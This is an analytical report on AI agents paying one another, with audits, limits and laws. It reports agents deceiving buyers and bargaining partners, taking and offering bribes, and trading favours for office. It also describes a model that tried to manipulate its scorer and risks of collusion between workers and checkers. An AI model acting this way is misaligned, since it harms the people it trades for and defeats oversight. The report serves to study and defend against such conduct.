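Baltaji and Varshney also added a scripted member that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round. In half of all games, they disclosed past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's decisions on them, and fines. The table gives average group earnings per round for GPT-5.6 Luna. The group would earn 50 if nobody contributed, and an average of 125 if everyone contributed everything and the leader imposed no fines.

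| Leader's instructions | Fines only | Payments allowed | Payments and a scripted briber |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own earnings, no disclosure** | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 |
| **Own earnings, disclosure** | 98.4 | 78.5 | 61.2 |
| **Own and group earnings, no disclosure** | 84.8 | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| **Own and group earnings, disclosure** | 88.6 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| **Group earnings first, no disclosure** | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 |
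| **Group earnings first, disclosure** | 98.3 | 90.0 | 72.1 |

Allowing payments reduced group earnings under every kind of leader. Disclosure didn't prevent this, and with the scripted briber present, it made the reduction significantly larger unless the leader put the group first. Members could see a free rider pay to avoid consequences and probably followed its example, since they contributed less and made many more offers of their own.

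In groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, by contrast, members hardly ever offered the leader anything, and leaders usually imposed heavier fines on the few who did. Yet when leaders considered only their own earnings and payments were not disclosed, allowing payments reduced the group's earnings from 83.3 to 73.7, because members contributed less and leaders imposed larger fines. Allowing payments can therefore harm a group even if almost nobody offers a bribe.

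Members in the experiment chose whether to make an offer, so those who paid may also have differed in other ways, such as how they had behaved in earlier rounds. No game included a scripted free rider that paid no bribes, so the last column combines the effect of the bribes with the effect of watching someone contribute nothing. The experiment also does not show that payments taught leaders to be lenient, since leaders may have been willing to take bribes from the first round.

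An agent may also offer favours to win a position of power. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had five agents play a similar contribution game and elect a manager every five rounds. The manager could spend a token to add 3 to another agent's payoff or take 3 away. When the job was unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus made private deals. With a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also made them, and Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 deals per 100 turns. GPT-4o never made any. The deals were promises in private messages, such as favours in exchange for votes, rather than direct transfers. But they show that rewarding agents for holding an office can lead them to trade favours for it.

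A bribe also needs a willing recipient. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), a secret tool worked only if two agents agreed to use it, so a single model that refused blocked most of the alliances that other models wanted. The risk from a payment channel similarly depends on which models share it. Of the two models that Baltaji and Varshney tested, one often offered bribes to leaders that rewarded bribery, while the other rarely did.

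### Markets and bargaining

In simulated markets, where agents pay one another for goods, the most common danger is a seller that takes the money without having what it promised. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market with 100 agents, each of which buys and sells for a fictional user. The researchers ran the market for 30 simulated days, then gave 20 of the agents a new model, and sometimes new instructions, and ran it for seven more days. The simulator keeps its own record of who owns each item and what condition it is in, so the researchers could check sellers' claims.

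With ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Transaction targets and deadlines made every model do so more often. When the researchers instructed agents to exploit other traders, more of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the seller lacked the item or had overstated its condition. The share of such deals rose from 15.4 to 33.4 per cent, and to 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from goods the sellers never had.

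The platform counted a deal as complete when both sides confirmed it, even if the buyer hadn't received the item. x402 has a similar weakness. Tests outside simulations are rarer. Wang and colleagues compare their simulation with Project Deal, in which agents traded people's actual belongings for a week. Project Deal examined how the choice of model affected the deals people got, but it didn't put agents under pressure to cheat.

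Agents can also mislead each other about price. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, only one side knew the other's price limit. A language-model judge rated how honest the informed side was about its own limit on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The average ratings ranged from about 1.0 to 1.3.

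The models were willing to mislead but did not yet profit much from it. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, the buyer still took between 58 and 70 per cent of the available gain, because it opened with bold offers while the seller made less demanding ones and conceded more.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded its own bargaining profit. The model got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, prices moved in the seller's favour and the total gain fell.

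In this training, the price the other side agreed to pay determined the model's reward, so payment also served as reward, as it did for the agent that sold research summaries. The buyers weren't trying to teach the seller to mislead, and nobody seems to have tested how well a buyer could deliberately use prices to shape what a seller learns.

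## What could an auditor detect?

Suppose an auditor suspects that a customer is using its payments to teach another company's agent to flatter. The auditor would have to establish who paid whom, for what behaviour, what the recipient learned, and who lost. Each question needs a different record:

| Question | Record needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Who paid whom?** | Payment log, and proof of who controls each wallet | Anyone can read a public ledger, but only the wallet provider may know the owners |
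| **For what behaviour?** | Contract terms, or the request and answer that went with each payment | Payer and recipient |
| **What did the recipient learn?** | Training history, or dated copies of its memory | The recipient's developer or operator |
| **Who lost?** | Results of a comparable run without payments | Nobody, until someone carries out the run |

An x402 payment leaves two addresses and an amount on the ledger, but not the request it paid for. Private records may not link the payment to the request either. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, found that every settlement in a live payment system had an agent identifier, but only 0.47 per cent had a session identifier. No single party sees all five sources of evidence they distinguish: the agent's reasoning, the payment request, the settlement, the seller's record, and the owner's authorisation.

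*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that even an agent that supervises others usually sees only their outputs, not their reasoning or the text in their context windows. If those agents explain a decision, they typically write the explanation afterwards. A developer who wants a record of their reasoning and context therefore has to save it as they work.

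An auditor with saved copies of the recipient can test what it learned by offering the same unpaid job to a copy from before the payments and to a current one. If only the current copy accepts, something changed the agent after the earlier copy was saved. Deleting the paid episodes from the agent's memory might narrow down the cause, though in Cahyono's experiments partial deletion often left the behaviour in place.

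### A comparison test

To find out who lost, the auditor needs two runs that start from the same copies of the agents and the same tasks, one with the payment channel and one without. For each party i, the result after t rounds is

D_i(t) = i's total with the channel − i's total without it,

where the totals include all payments made and received. A negative figure means that the channel left the party worse off.

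An auditor can remove payments from the comparison run in two ways, depending on the question. To test whether a recipient would have done better by refusing, the auditor should block only payments to that recipient. To test whether an outsider lost because of the payments, the auditor should block all of them. The two runs are the same if there is only one payer and one recipient, but they can differ when the payer can also bribe other agents.

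The test has to include outsiders, as the first-price auction described earlier shows. An audit of only the bidders would find that they all benefited from the payments, but the seller's result was −4.77 per auction.

### Why the time window matters

The free-fall contract of Guruganesh and colleagues pays generously for 600 rounds and nothing for the next 600. An auditor who compares the recipient's total with what it would have earned by refusing, or under a fixed share of 2/3, gets these results:

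| Audit covers | Compared with refusing | Compared with a fixed share of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rounds 1 to 600** | +100 | 0 |
| **Rounds 1 to 900** | +50 | −100 |
| **Rounds 1 to 1,200** | 0 | −200 |
| **Rounds 601 to 1,200 only** | −100 | −200 |

Halfway through, the arrangement looks fair by either standard. Even the complete record doesn't show that the recipient would have done better by refusing. The last row makes the arrangement look worse than it was because it omits the earlier, generous payments.

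An auditor should therefore plot the difference over time instead of reporting one total. Here it climbs to 100 and then falls steadily. At round 700, an auditor can't know how far it will fall, but can see from the payment log that the recipient is still succeeding and no longer getting paid. This is reason enough to alert the recipient's owner, well before the difference reaches zero.

### What comparison runs cost

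Learning agents can behave differently from run to run, so one pair of runs proves little. By the usual rule of thumb, an auditor who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of size d needs about

16 × (s/d)²

runs of each kind, where s is the standard deviation of the totals between runs. A loss half as large as s would require 64 runs with the channel and 64 without.

Running a simple simulation both with and without payments takes little computing time. Liu and colleagues timed a learning algorithm on a game with 256 players and five actions each. It took 145.42 seconds without payments and 153.33 seconds with them, so most of the time for a second run goes to repeating the rest of the simulation. With language models, every decision costs money, and Tewolde reports that CoopEval's comparison of six models took more than 50,000 decisions.

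Nobody can rerun a live market, because the other participants have moved on. A platform could instead close the channel for a random selection of agents and compare them with the rest. This needs no copies, but the two groups still trade with each other, so payments in one group can affect the other's results.

### Auditing an agent that nobody can rerun

An auditor could instead work from the agent's own records. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) develops such an audit for sellers that set prices by algorithm. The auditor needs records of each price, how much buyers bought at that price, and the probabilities with which the algorithm chose among possible prices. From these, the auditor can estimate what the seller would have earned at other prices.

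For example, suppose an item costs the seller $1, and in each of 100 rounds the seller charges $4 with probability 0.9 and $3 with probability 0.1. It sells in 45 of 90 rounds at $4 and in 8 of 10 at $3. The seller's average profit is $1.50 a round at $4 and $1.60 at $3, so it would have gained about 10 cents a round by replacing $4 with $3. If such a gain persists over a long record, the seller fails the audit, because a competitive seller would have switched prices.

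The audit tests for swap regret, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret, because the weaker no-regret standard can miss manipulation. In a market they constructed, one seller manipulates another, a mean-based learner, into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, yet both meet the weaker standard.

The same kind of calculation would expose the free-fall contract without a second run, as long as the auditor knows the recipient's costs.

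There are several ways for the audit to go wrong:

- **The seller may have too little data.** Ten rounds at $3 is a small sample. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), which introduced the approach, the test may fail to clear a well-behaved algorithm for this reason. Developers can add the necessary record-keeping and experimentation to any good algorithm at a small cost in performance.
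- **The seller may never try some prices.** It might always charge $2.99 and never $3.00, for instance. The original method could not audit such a seller. Hartline and colleagues assume the worst about the missing prices, and pass the seller only if its regret would still be low.
- **The auditor may not know the seller's costs.** If the item in the example had cost $2, the $4 price would have earned $1.00 a round and the $3 price only $0.80, so $4 would look like the right choice. In simulations, some sellers that charged too much passed because the auditor allowed for costs well above the real ones.
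- **The auditor may overestimate regret.** *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) notes that choosing the best replacement actions and scoring them on the same rounds biases the estimate upward. The remedy is to choose them on one half of the record and score them on the other.

Low regret doesn't rule out bribery either. In the second-price auction of Kolumbus and colleagues, where side payments leave the seller with nothing, neither bidder could earn more by bidding differently, so both would pass a regret test. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* reports a related result, that coordinated players showed no more regret than competing players whose choices had the same overall distribution. An auditor has to look at the payments or the seller's losses to catch such cases.

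### Inferring hidden payments from behaviour

An auditor may be able to infer secret payments from how the agents behave. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) starts with a record of the agents' actions but not their payoffs. It searches for the payoff rule that makes those actions most likely, given an assumption about how the agents learn.

In their model, each agent keeps a score for every action. After each round, it updates all of them:

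new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × what the action would have earned,

given what the other agents did. It then picks an action at random, favouring those with higher scores. To test a candidate payoff rule, DIML computes what each action would have earned under that rule, updates the scores, and compares the resulting probabilities with what the agents did next. It then adjusts the rule and repeats the process. The rule can be a neural network, so the auditor doesn't need to know its form.

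An and Du also analyse a simpler case in which each agent responds directly to the current payoffs. If an agent chooses action a with probability p(a) and action b with probability p(b), the difference between their payoffs is

u(a) − u(b) = (1/β) × ln(p(a)/p(b)),

where β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. Suppose B pulls the lever 75 per cent of the time and stands still 25 per cent of the time, and β is 2. Pulling must then be worth ln(3)/2, or about 0.55, more to B than standing still. Since pulling costs B 1, someone must be giving it about 1.55 more for pulling than for standing still.

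The calculation recovers only the difference in reward between pulling and standing still, so an auditor can't distinguish a payment of 1.55 for pulling from a fine of 1.55 for standing still, or identify who paid. The estimate also depends on β. If β were 1 instead of 2, the same behaviour would imply a payment of about 2.10. If the auditor has the cost of pulling wrong, the estimated payment will be wrong by the same amount.

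An and Du tested DIML on simulated learners:

- With four agents and a randomly generated payoff rule, DIML recovered the payoff differences more accurately than a method that estimated a separate payoff for every combination of actions.
- With three agents facing congestion charges or subsidies for public goods, a method that already knew the form of the rule had almost no error. DIML came reasonably close without that knowledge.
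- With 40 to 300 agents, DIML still recovered payoff differences accurately, but became worse at predicting how the whole group would behave if the agents learned differently.

When the researchers gave DIML incorrect settings for the learning process, such as the wrong β, its predictions became much less reliable. This is a serious obstacle with language-model agents, because there is no established formula for how they learn from payments. The agents also have to explore widely enough to reveal how they respond to different situations. An and Du also assume that the payoff rule stays the same, whereas the payer in a free-fall contract changes it halfway through.

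### Payments that a log misses

A payment log doesn't show favours, such as the promises that agents traded for votes in the experiments of Seyedin and colleagues. It also doesn't show money sent through a different platform or blockchain. An auditor would need the agents' messages to find the favours, and the cooperation of other payment companies to find the money.

Overpaying for a genuine service is harder to spot because it leaves an ordinary entry in the log. Srivastava and Paul, of the company Gordon AI, tested fraud detectors on simulated purchases. When a genuine seller fraudulently charged 15 to 70 per cent more than its quoted price, the detectors flagged 3 per cent of cases, compared with 6.5 per cent of honest sessions. But 14.6 per cent of honest purchases also cost over 15 per cent more than quoted, so a stricter detector would have had to stop many of them.

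Among other disguises, the detectors flagged 53 per cent of cases in which an agent split a payment to stay under a limit, but none in which it rotated among recipients. They performed no better than chance on 8 of the 20 types of fraud. These were frauds against the payer's owner, who has a reason to complain. A bribe could be harder to detect, because both the payer and the recipient want to hide it.

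Small payments are also hard to audit. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, so a human review costing $1 would cost 143 times as much as the payment. They conclude that people should review an agent once enough evidence has built up, rather than review individual payments. Reviewing payments one by one becomes affordable if they are typically worth more than about 50 cents.

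Circular payments create the opposite problem by filling the log with trade that never happened. Ling and colleagues explain why the usual signs of fake trading don't work for agents. Investigators look for accounts that act automatically, send identical round amounts, and get their money from the same source. Honest agents do all of this too, since they buy at fixed prices and a company may fund all its customers' agents from one treasury.

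An auditor can still use the test described earlier and check whether money leaves the group. Ling and colleagues found four groups that moved about $779,000 among their own wallets without using them to send anything to outsiders. This test can expose fake sales but not bribes, because a bribe goes to someone outside the group.

### Fake ratings

A payer can also reward an agent with a good rating, or buy a good rating for itself. The best evidence on fake ratings concerns ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchain registries where agents can list themselves and receive ratings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every rating on three blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May. An agent's owner can't rate it from the wallet that owns it, but can from a new wallet.

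To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues looked for wallets that had received their first funds from the same source:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task** | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| **Reviewers flagged for shared funding** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
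| **Median cost of raising an agent's score above 90** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The cost is so low because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and allows almost any number as a rating. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, a reviewer submits

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but the median agent would still need only one more rating of 100 to raise its average above 90.

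The flagged shares may be too high because honest reviewers can share a funder, as Ling and colleagues' point about treasuries implies. But many groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and tags, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone paid for the ratings or lost money by trusting them.

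More recent figures come from *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, by the tracking site ASPERN. In its data, ten addresses gave 38 per cent of the 817,827 ratings, and 149,311 of the 167,641 agents had exactly one rater. These figures are worth following up, but the ten addresses could belong to monitoring services that rate agents automatically.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, limiting each funder's influence, and requiring each rating to refer to a real payment or task. A seller could meet the payment requirement by paying itself from another wallet, so the registry would also have to check that the money left the seller's group.

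*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates providers by tracing payments outward from the network that a particular buyer already trusts. Payments among fake accounts count for little unless they connect to that network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of those buyers' total spending. The paper estimates that manipulation is about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers.

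Even so, a good score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces scores with links of limited capacity between agents. If honest agents extend only two links to a dishonest group, each with a capacity of 10, they can never have more than 20 at risk there at once, however many fake identities the group creates. Approving a payment costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is too much for one-cent purchases.

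### Mechanism cards

Auditors would have an easier task if platforms published how their payment arrangements work. AI companies already publish model cards, which describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it falls short. Tewolde proposes a similar mechanism card for any arrangement meant to help agents cooperate. It would disclose:

- what infrastructure the arrangement needs,
- the formal model behind it and what that model guarantees,
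- which implementation the developers tested, and
- how well it performed and what safety failures they observed.

The card for the contracts in CoopEval would list the platform's ability to enforce payments as a requirement. It would include the theoretical guarantee that contracts can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. It would describe how agents propose and vote on contracts, since a different procedure might give different results. It would report both the average score and how unevenly the gains were divided. It would have to list harm to outsiders as untested.

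A card for a payment channel should also give the results of the comparison test for every affected party and the number of rounds the test covered. It should list the records the platform keeps and how long it keeps them, because an auditor can't reconstruct an agent's memory after the operator has overwritten it. Tewolde's proposal doesn't go into this detail, and even a detailed card would describe only the channels the platform knows about.

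## What limits and laws would apply to agents that pay?

No single limit stops every abuse of a payment channel, and several of the stronger ones also prevent useful cooperation. Two limits seem to have few enough drawbacks to adopt almost everywhere: agents shouldn't be able to write to one another's training signals, and a worker agent shouldn't be able to pay the agent that checks its work. The law already covers many of the remaining cases, because it usually treats an agent's payment as its owner's. The law is weakest when no person intended the payment. None of the laws and official guides discussed below specifically forbids using payments to shape what another agent learns.

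### What each limit stops, misses and costs

| Limit | Stops | Misses | Cooperation it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No write access to another agent's training signal** | Direct rewards, and the easiest forgeries | Payments that a developer later counts as reward, and entries in memory | Learned incentives such as those of LIO |
| **Cap on payment size** | Huge penalties and large bribes | Small bribes, and large ones in many parts | Any job that costs the recipient more than the cap |
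| **Spending mandate from a human** | Overspending, and purchases the owner didn't allow | Harm to anyone except the payer's owner | Good deals that nobody foresaw |
| **Escrow** | Broken promises to pay, and sellers that don't deliver | Bribes, and offers that openly fall to zero | Purchases too small to justify the fee |
| **Verified identity** | Crowds of fake accounts, and anonymous bribes | Abuse by a known company | Trade that depends on privacy |
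| **Notice before payments end** | Surprise periods of unpaid work | Recipients that don't act on the notice | Schemes that pay generously at first |
| **Right to refuse** | Payments that harm the recipient | Bribes that the recipient wants | Arrangements that a recipient rejects while still learning their value |
| **Ban on payments between competitors** | Paid bid-rigging | Collusion without payment | Subcontracting, and paying a rival to give way |
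| **Ban on payments from a worker to its checker** | Bought approval | Favours and shared interests | Very little |

Keeping other agents out of the training signal is easy to enforce, because the signal sits inside the developer's own systems. But if the developer retrains an agent on the revenue it earns, customers can influence the training signal through their payments. Charging one price for every research summary would prevent a customer from paying extra for flattery, but the customer could still buy more often from a flattering agent. Leaving revenue out of the reward is therefore safer.

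Hammond and colleagues, by contrast, recommend extending the methods by which agents learn to reward one another to the most advanced models, because these methods might prevent conflict. But they doubt any remedy that requires changing the objectives of agents from independent, self-interested developers. Between companies, payments are therefore more realistic than direct rewards.

Caps work best against schemes that depend on the threat of a huge payment. In the second-price auction described earlier, the proof requires a possible penalty of more than 40, so it wouldn't apply under a cap of 5. But in the first-price auction, a payment of 3 is enough to take most of the seller's revenue. A cap of less than 1 would prevent that, but it would also prevent A from paying B to pull the lever. The platform would have to add up each owner's payments, since an agent can split a bribe among several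 wallets.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including payments. Nobody can approve thousands of one-cent purchases, and IMDA also describes arrangements in which an agent needs approval only above a set amount. It warns that people who approve too many requests stop examining them. A company can check for this by tracking how often its reviewers reject requests and how quickly they respond.

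One company in the guide, Dayos, sorts requests to its IT help desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles the safest 60 per cent alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. A company could treat small payments the same way, but because stablecoin transfers are hard to reverse, the case for automating them would have to rest on the small amounts at stake.

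Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done, protects a recipient from a payer that breaks its word. It wouldn't help against the free-fall contract, in which the payer breaks no promise. The payer openly cuts its offer to nothing, so the escrow holder would correctly pay out nothing.

A notice period would help there only if someone acts on it. If the payer had to announce the change in advance, the recipient's owner could stop the agent at round 600 and keep the 100 it had earned. Without that intervention, a mean-based learner would continue working, because an announcement doesn't change its running totals. The notice rule should cover only changes in the offer, because if it guaranteed payment for failed work, a recipient could stop trying and still collect. Even then, the rule could discourage generous early payments like those that benefited both sides in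 the four-action example.

A right to refuse protects a recipient that can judge an offer, but a recipient that gains from a bribe has no reason to refuse it. A notice period has the opposite weakness. In Chelărescu's experiments, the right to refuse also ended cooperation.

### Identity, rivals and checkers

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how verified identity could work. Each agent would have a permanent identifier linked to a cryptographic key. A marketplace could then sign a credential stating that a seller had completed its sales, and a buyer that trusted the marketplace could check the signature. An agent could also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget.

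A seller can earn credentials, like ratings, through fake sales to its own wallets. Hammond and colleagues point out that identity also lets an agent build a reputation for carrying out threats. But an agent with a known owner is easier to punish for doing so.

IMDA asks companies to tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and to record whether the agent is acting independently or for someone. An agent's permissions should expire, and users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. But IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well for agents that serve several people or create other agents. A bribe that passes through three such agents might be hard to trace to the person who benefits.

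A ban on payments between competitors would stop the auction schemes, but competitors can collude without paying. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Such a ban can also prevent deals that look harmless. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user wants more. They present this as a benefit of agent markets, and both users do benefit. But if the assistants were bidding for the room, one bidder has paid another to drop out, and the hotel may get a lower price. Whether to allow such deals therefore depends on the seller's losses as well as the users' gains.

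The ban on agents paying their checkers is easier to justify. Many proposals for making AI safe use one agent to oversee another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that collusion between the two would undermine these proposals. The operator can pay for the checking instead, at a rate that doesn't depend on the verdict, so the ban has almost no downside.

Limits on payment won't make checkers safe on their own, because there are other ways to corrupt a checker. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama model on documents about manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when told that another language model would do the scoring, but never when told that a person would.

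### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, would go further and separate agents' trade from human markets to some degree. They define a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin (whether they are designed or arise on their own) and by permeability (how much events inside can affect the human economy, and vice versa).

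Permeability is a matter of degree:

- In a sealed test economy, agents trade tokens that have no use outside it.
- In a partly separate economy, agents use their own currency, and their owners can exchange it for ordinary money only within limits, perhaps with a person overseeing the exchange.
- In a fully permeable economy, agents trade in ordinary markets with ordinary money.

x402 is close to the permeable end, because it runs mainly on dollar stablecoins. Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned, highly permeable economy to emerge by default. They don't recommend the other extreme either, since a completely sealed economy would be useless to people.

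Their main worry is that a crisis in agent markets could spread to the wider economy. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading algorithms contributed to the fall. A limit on exchanging agent currency for dollars would slow down both a crisis and a thief. Suppose each owner can convert at most $10 a day. A seller that cheats other agents out of $1,000 would need 100 days to withdraw it all, which gives investigators time to freeze the account, but an honest seller with $1,000 would have to wait just as long.

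Separation does much less to prevent bribery and exploitation inside the sandbox. An agent that can spend tokens on computing time will value them even if its owner can't convert them into dollars, so another agent can still bribe it. A recipient can also form a habit of working without pay, whatever the currency. Tomašev and colleagues accept that selfish and exploitative behaviour could arise inside the sandbox, and argue that a less permeable boundary would keep it from becoming real fraud. That holds for a test economy, but once people depend on what the agents do, a corrupted decision can harm them even if no money crosses the boundary.

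Nobody can impose separation alone because, as Tomašev and colleagues stress, permeability depends on the choices of everyone who runs a market or an exchange. A single platform that offers unlimited withdrawals could undo the others' restraint.

One proposal for oversight inside an economy of AI agents has three tiers. AI monitors would watch transactions as they happen, automated adjudicators would place temporary holds on suspicious ones, and human experts would take the hardest cases. This suits the speed of agent payments, but the first two tiers are agents judging other agents, so a ban on paying checkers would have to cover them too.

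### The case for open markets

One argument for letting agents trade freely is that when one agent answers a user with help from three others, a central planner may not know which of them was useful. If each agent pays the next for its contribution, credit passes back along the chain. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to reward good work and encourage agents to specialise. They also doubt that any central body could combine the preferences of millions of users.

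In a traffic study by Geffner and colleagues, a planner controlled most of the vehicles. No strategy available to the planner was both worthwhile for each participant and able to withstand competition, and the best overall result required decentralised competition. This is one model of traffic, but it shows that central control can fail even at coordination, where it might seem strongest.

Restrictions can also protect established companies. If agents could trade only within one company's platform, a new seller would need that company's permission. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for open standards that let agents from different developers find and pay one another. This is in tension with their wish for insulation, because a crisis can spread through every new connection between markets. They suggest settling such questions through supervised trials with a limited purpose, such as managing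 a university campus's energy use.

Even with free entry, open markets can disadvantage users with weaker agents. Early studies found that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Giving every user the same amount of agent currency would equalise budgets, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that a better agent could still bid more skilfully.

These arguments support a free market in services much better than they support unrestricted side payments. Payment for useful work reveals to the market what the work is worth, but paying a rival to bid low conceals what the item is worth, so the argument from information counts against it.

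### Treating supervisors and workers as principals and agents

Rauba and colleagues want developers to borrow from the economics of employment. A principal delegates work to an agent that knows things the principal doesn't and may want different things. Economists call it adverse selection when the agent hides what it is like before it gets the job, and moral hazard when it hides what it does afterwards.

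Their example of moral hazard is a gold mine. The miner finds $2,000 worth of gold with probability 2/3 by working hard and 1/3 by shirking, and otherwise finds $500 worth. The employer sees the gold but not the effort. With a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the employer expects

(1/3 × 2,000) + (2/3 × 500) = $1,000.

In their example, a bonus of $100 for the larger find is enough to make hard work worthwhile. The employer then expects

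(2/3 × 1,900) + (1/3 × 500) ≈ $1,433.

More generally, a designer can restrict what may happen, as a ban on paying checkers does, or change what each outcome pays, as the miner's bonus does.

Rauba and colleagues argue that language-model agents meet both conditions of the theory. Each has information that its supervisor can't easily inspect, and experiments have found models pursuing goals that conflict with their instructions. They answer the objection that language models aren't rational in the economist's sense by saying that people aren't either, and that developers at least train models to optimise an objective. Even if better technology could let supervisors see everything, they argue, a supervisor that had to inspect all of the work would gain little by delegating it.

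The first reply is the weaker one because it relies on a bonus, which works on the miner because the miner wants money. A language-model agent trained on one objective may not care about a bonus unrelated to that objective, so the designer has to know what the agent values. Rauba and colleagues also admit that it isn't clear what a contract with a language model would be, and suggest treating a model's public release as the point at which it is "hired".

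Their proposal also deals mainly with agents that cheat their principals. In the free-fall contract, the principal exploits the agent, and in the auctions, the payer and recipient cooperate against a seller. Even the best possible incentive scheme for the supervisor would solve neither problem. The theory is most useful inside one company, where the developer owns both agents and wants the supervisor to succeed.

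### Limits on promises and on learning

Binding contracts produced the best cooperation in the experiments with language models, but binding promises also make threats credible. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware is more effective if the attacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. They would limit which commitments agents may make and develop fair ways to renegotiate them. A platform might enforce promises to pay for work but not promises to pay a penalty for changing a bid. This rule would still allow the Escape Room contract but would remove the main device in the second-price auction.

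They also suggest that regulators of critical systems could limit the size and frequency of learning updates, or return agents to an earlier strategy when their behaviour crosses a threshold. A developer that updates an agent once a month has time to test what the new version has learned from the payments before releasing it. But an agent that has learned a bad habit would keep it for up to a month. Restoring an older copy would remove the habit at once, along with everything useful the agent had learned since.

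### Who answers for a payment that no person ordered?

American, EU and British law do not treat an AI agent as a legal person. The agent cannot own the money in its wallet or pay damages, so liability has to fall on a person or company.

American law already settles some questions about contracts made by electronic agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, lets these agents form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 adds that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. An owner therefore can't escape a contract just because nobody approved it, but could still argue that the agent had no authority to make it.

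Liability is harder to establish when an agent harms outsiders. It often requires that someone failed to take reasonable care, and Hammond and colleagues note that the harm may be one that neither the developer nor the user intended or expected. Courts have so far said little about what developers or users should expect an agent to do. If several owners are at fault, joint and several liability would let the victim claim the whole loss from any one of them.

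Tomašev and colleagues would instead treat a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, like a corporation. This avoids having to find the one agent that caused the harm. But a group of agents from five companies may not have a corporation's assets or directors, so the law would still have to decide which company pays.

The main bodies of law and guidance compare as follows:

| Rules | Whom they bind | Do they reach a payment that no person ordered? | Who is liable |
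|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition law** | Businesses, and in the United States individuals too | Probably, if the payment shows an agreement between firms | The firms that took part, and sometimes their staff |
| **Bribery and kickback laws** | People and companies that pay or take bribes | Doubtful, since most offences require intent or knowledge | The payer and the recipient, and in the UK a company that failed to prevent the bribe |
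| **Payment-services rules** | Banks and payment companies | Yes, in deciding whether the customer authorised it | The provider if the customer did not, and otherwise usually the customer |
| **Stablecoin rules** | Issuers and some service providers | Only indirectly | The issuer, for its own duties and not for the purpose of a payment |
| **EU AI Act** | Mainly providers and deployers of AI systems | Only if the system falls under one of its prohibitions or duties | The provider or deployer |
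| **Singapore and NIST guidance** | Nobody | Singapore's guide covers it, as advice | Whoever is liable under existing law |

### Payments between competitors

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat bid-rigging as illegal whether or not it did any good, and paying a rival to bid low is a standard form of it. Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses, and the UK's Competition Act 1998 has a similar rule. A company that tells its agent to pay rival bidders clearly risks breaking these laws. Two holidaymakers whose assistants make a deal over a room would normally fall outside the EU rule, because they aren't acting as businesses.

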